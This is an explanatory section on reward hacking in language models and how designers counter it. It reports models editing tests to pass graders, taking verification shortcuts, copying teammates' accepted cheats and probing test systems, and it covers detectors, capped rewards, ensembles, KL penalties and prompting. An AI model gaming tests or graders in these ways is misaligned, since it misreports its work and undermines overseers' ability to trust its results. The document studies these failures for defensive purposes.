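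Rewarding a model for cheating strengthens its tendency to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. On one coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was then 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training. The same training raised the gap of another model, Kimi K2.5, by less, from 2 points to 15.

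A better reward doesn't fully solve this problem. When the reward is correct, a model that tries to satisfy the grader gets the same reward as one that tries to do what the designer wants, so training doesn't favor either one. The line robot that learned to move right instead of toward the goal is a simpler example of the same problem.

### Better tests and graders

If a model exploits a specific loophole, the designer can close it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or changing a function that affects the score. Simple changes to the environments cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

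The reward may explain part of this. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and the grader misses one cheat in ten. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average, which is more than honest work earns if it succeeds less than 10% of the time. If a task is impossible, only cheating can earn a reward. When seven honest attempts fail and one cheat passes, GRPO makes the cheat much more likely next time.

Anthropic has added a task with no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests, after its earlier checks failed to predict severe misbehaviour. It is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Another option is to reward models for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. The grader would have to identify which tasks are impossible, since otherwise a model could earn the reward by giving up on solvable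 ones.

Checking the work more carefully also helps. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the model, a language-model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. Unclear cases, such as the chess game, are harder for any judge because people disagree about them.

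Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents who see it from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's attempt. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A system that stores attempts for other agents to learn from should therefore probably delete cheats instead of labelling them. The agents copied what they saw without further training, so the experiments don't measure how a training reward would affect this copying.

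### Limiting what an error can earn

A learned reward often has no single loophole to close. Designers can instead limit how much a model gains from the reward model's mistakes.

One way is to put a ceiling on the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Jiayi Fu and colleagues replace the reward model's score r with

1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer 2 points better than the reference earns 0.88, and one that the reward model mistakenly puts 1,000 points ahead earns almost exactly 1. The mistake is now worth 0.12 more than the good answer instead of 998. With two fairly small language models, this method's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was at least five percentage points higher than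 those of the competing methods.

The ceiling doesn't change which answer scores higher, so a reward model that scores long answers higher still does. It also makes the reward nearly flat for very good answers. Going from 5 to 6 points above the reference raises the reward by only 0.004, which leaves the model being trained little to learn from.

Designers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and penalize answers on which they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. If three reward models give one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 8 and 1, the first wins because its lowest score is higher, even though the second has the higher average. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues found that such cautious scoring improved best-of-n results by up to 70%. But it can't remove an error that all the reward models share,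 such as overrating long answers, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes.

The third approach is a KL penalty, which worked much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A penalty is better at blocking rare exploits than at stopping a model from using common ones more often. Raising the share of answers that use an exploit from one in a million to 99% adds about 13.6 to the KL divergence, if the answers otherwise stay the same, but starting from 33%, the rate in Vaid's first round, adds only about 1.0. Strengthening the penalty would also hold back useful changes of the same size.

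### Changing the instructions

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the flawed reward in place and changes the training instructions to say that exploiting it is acceptable. The model may still learn the exploit, but it no longer learns that disobeying its instructions is rewarded. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, a one-line change reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model exploited the reward more than 99% of the time. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy, since it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. It also doesn't make the model better at the intended task, because training still rewards the exploit.

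Telling a finished model not to cheat is simpler, and Kouremetis measured how well it works. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more than before, though some of those increases may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt. The kind of cheating also changed, with models searching the web less and probing the test system more.
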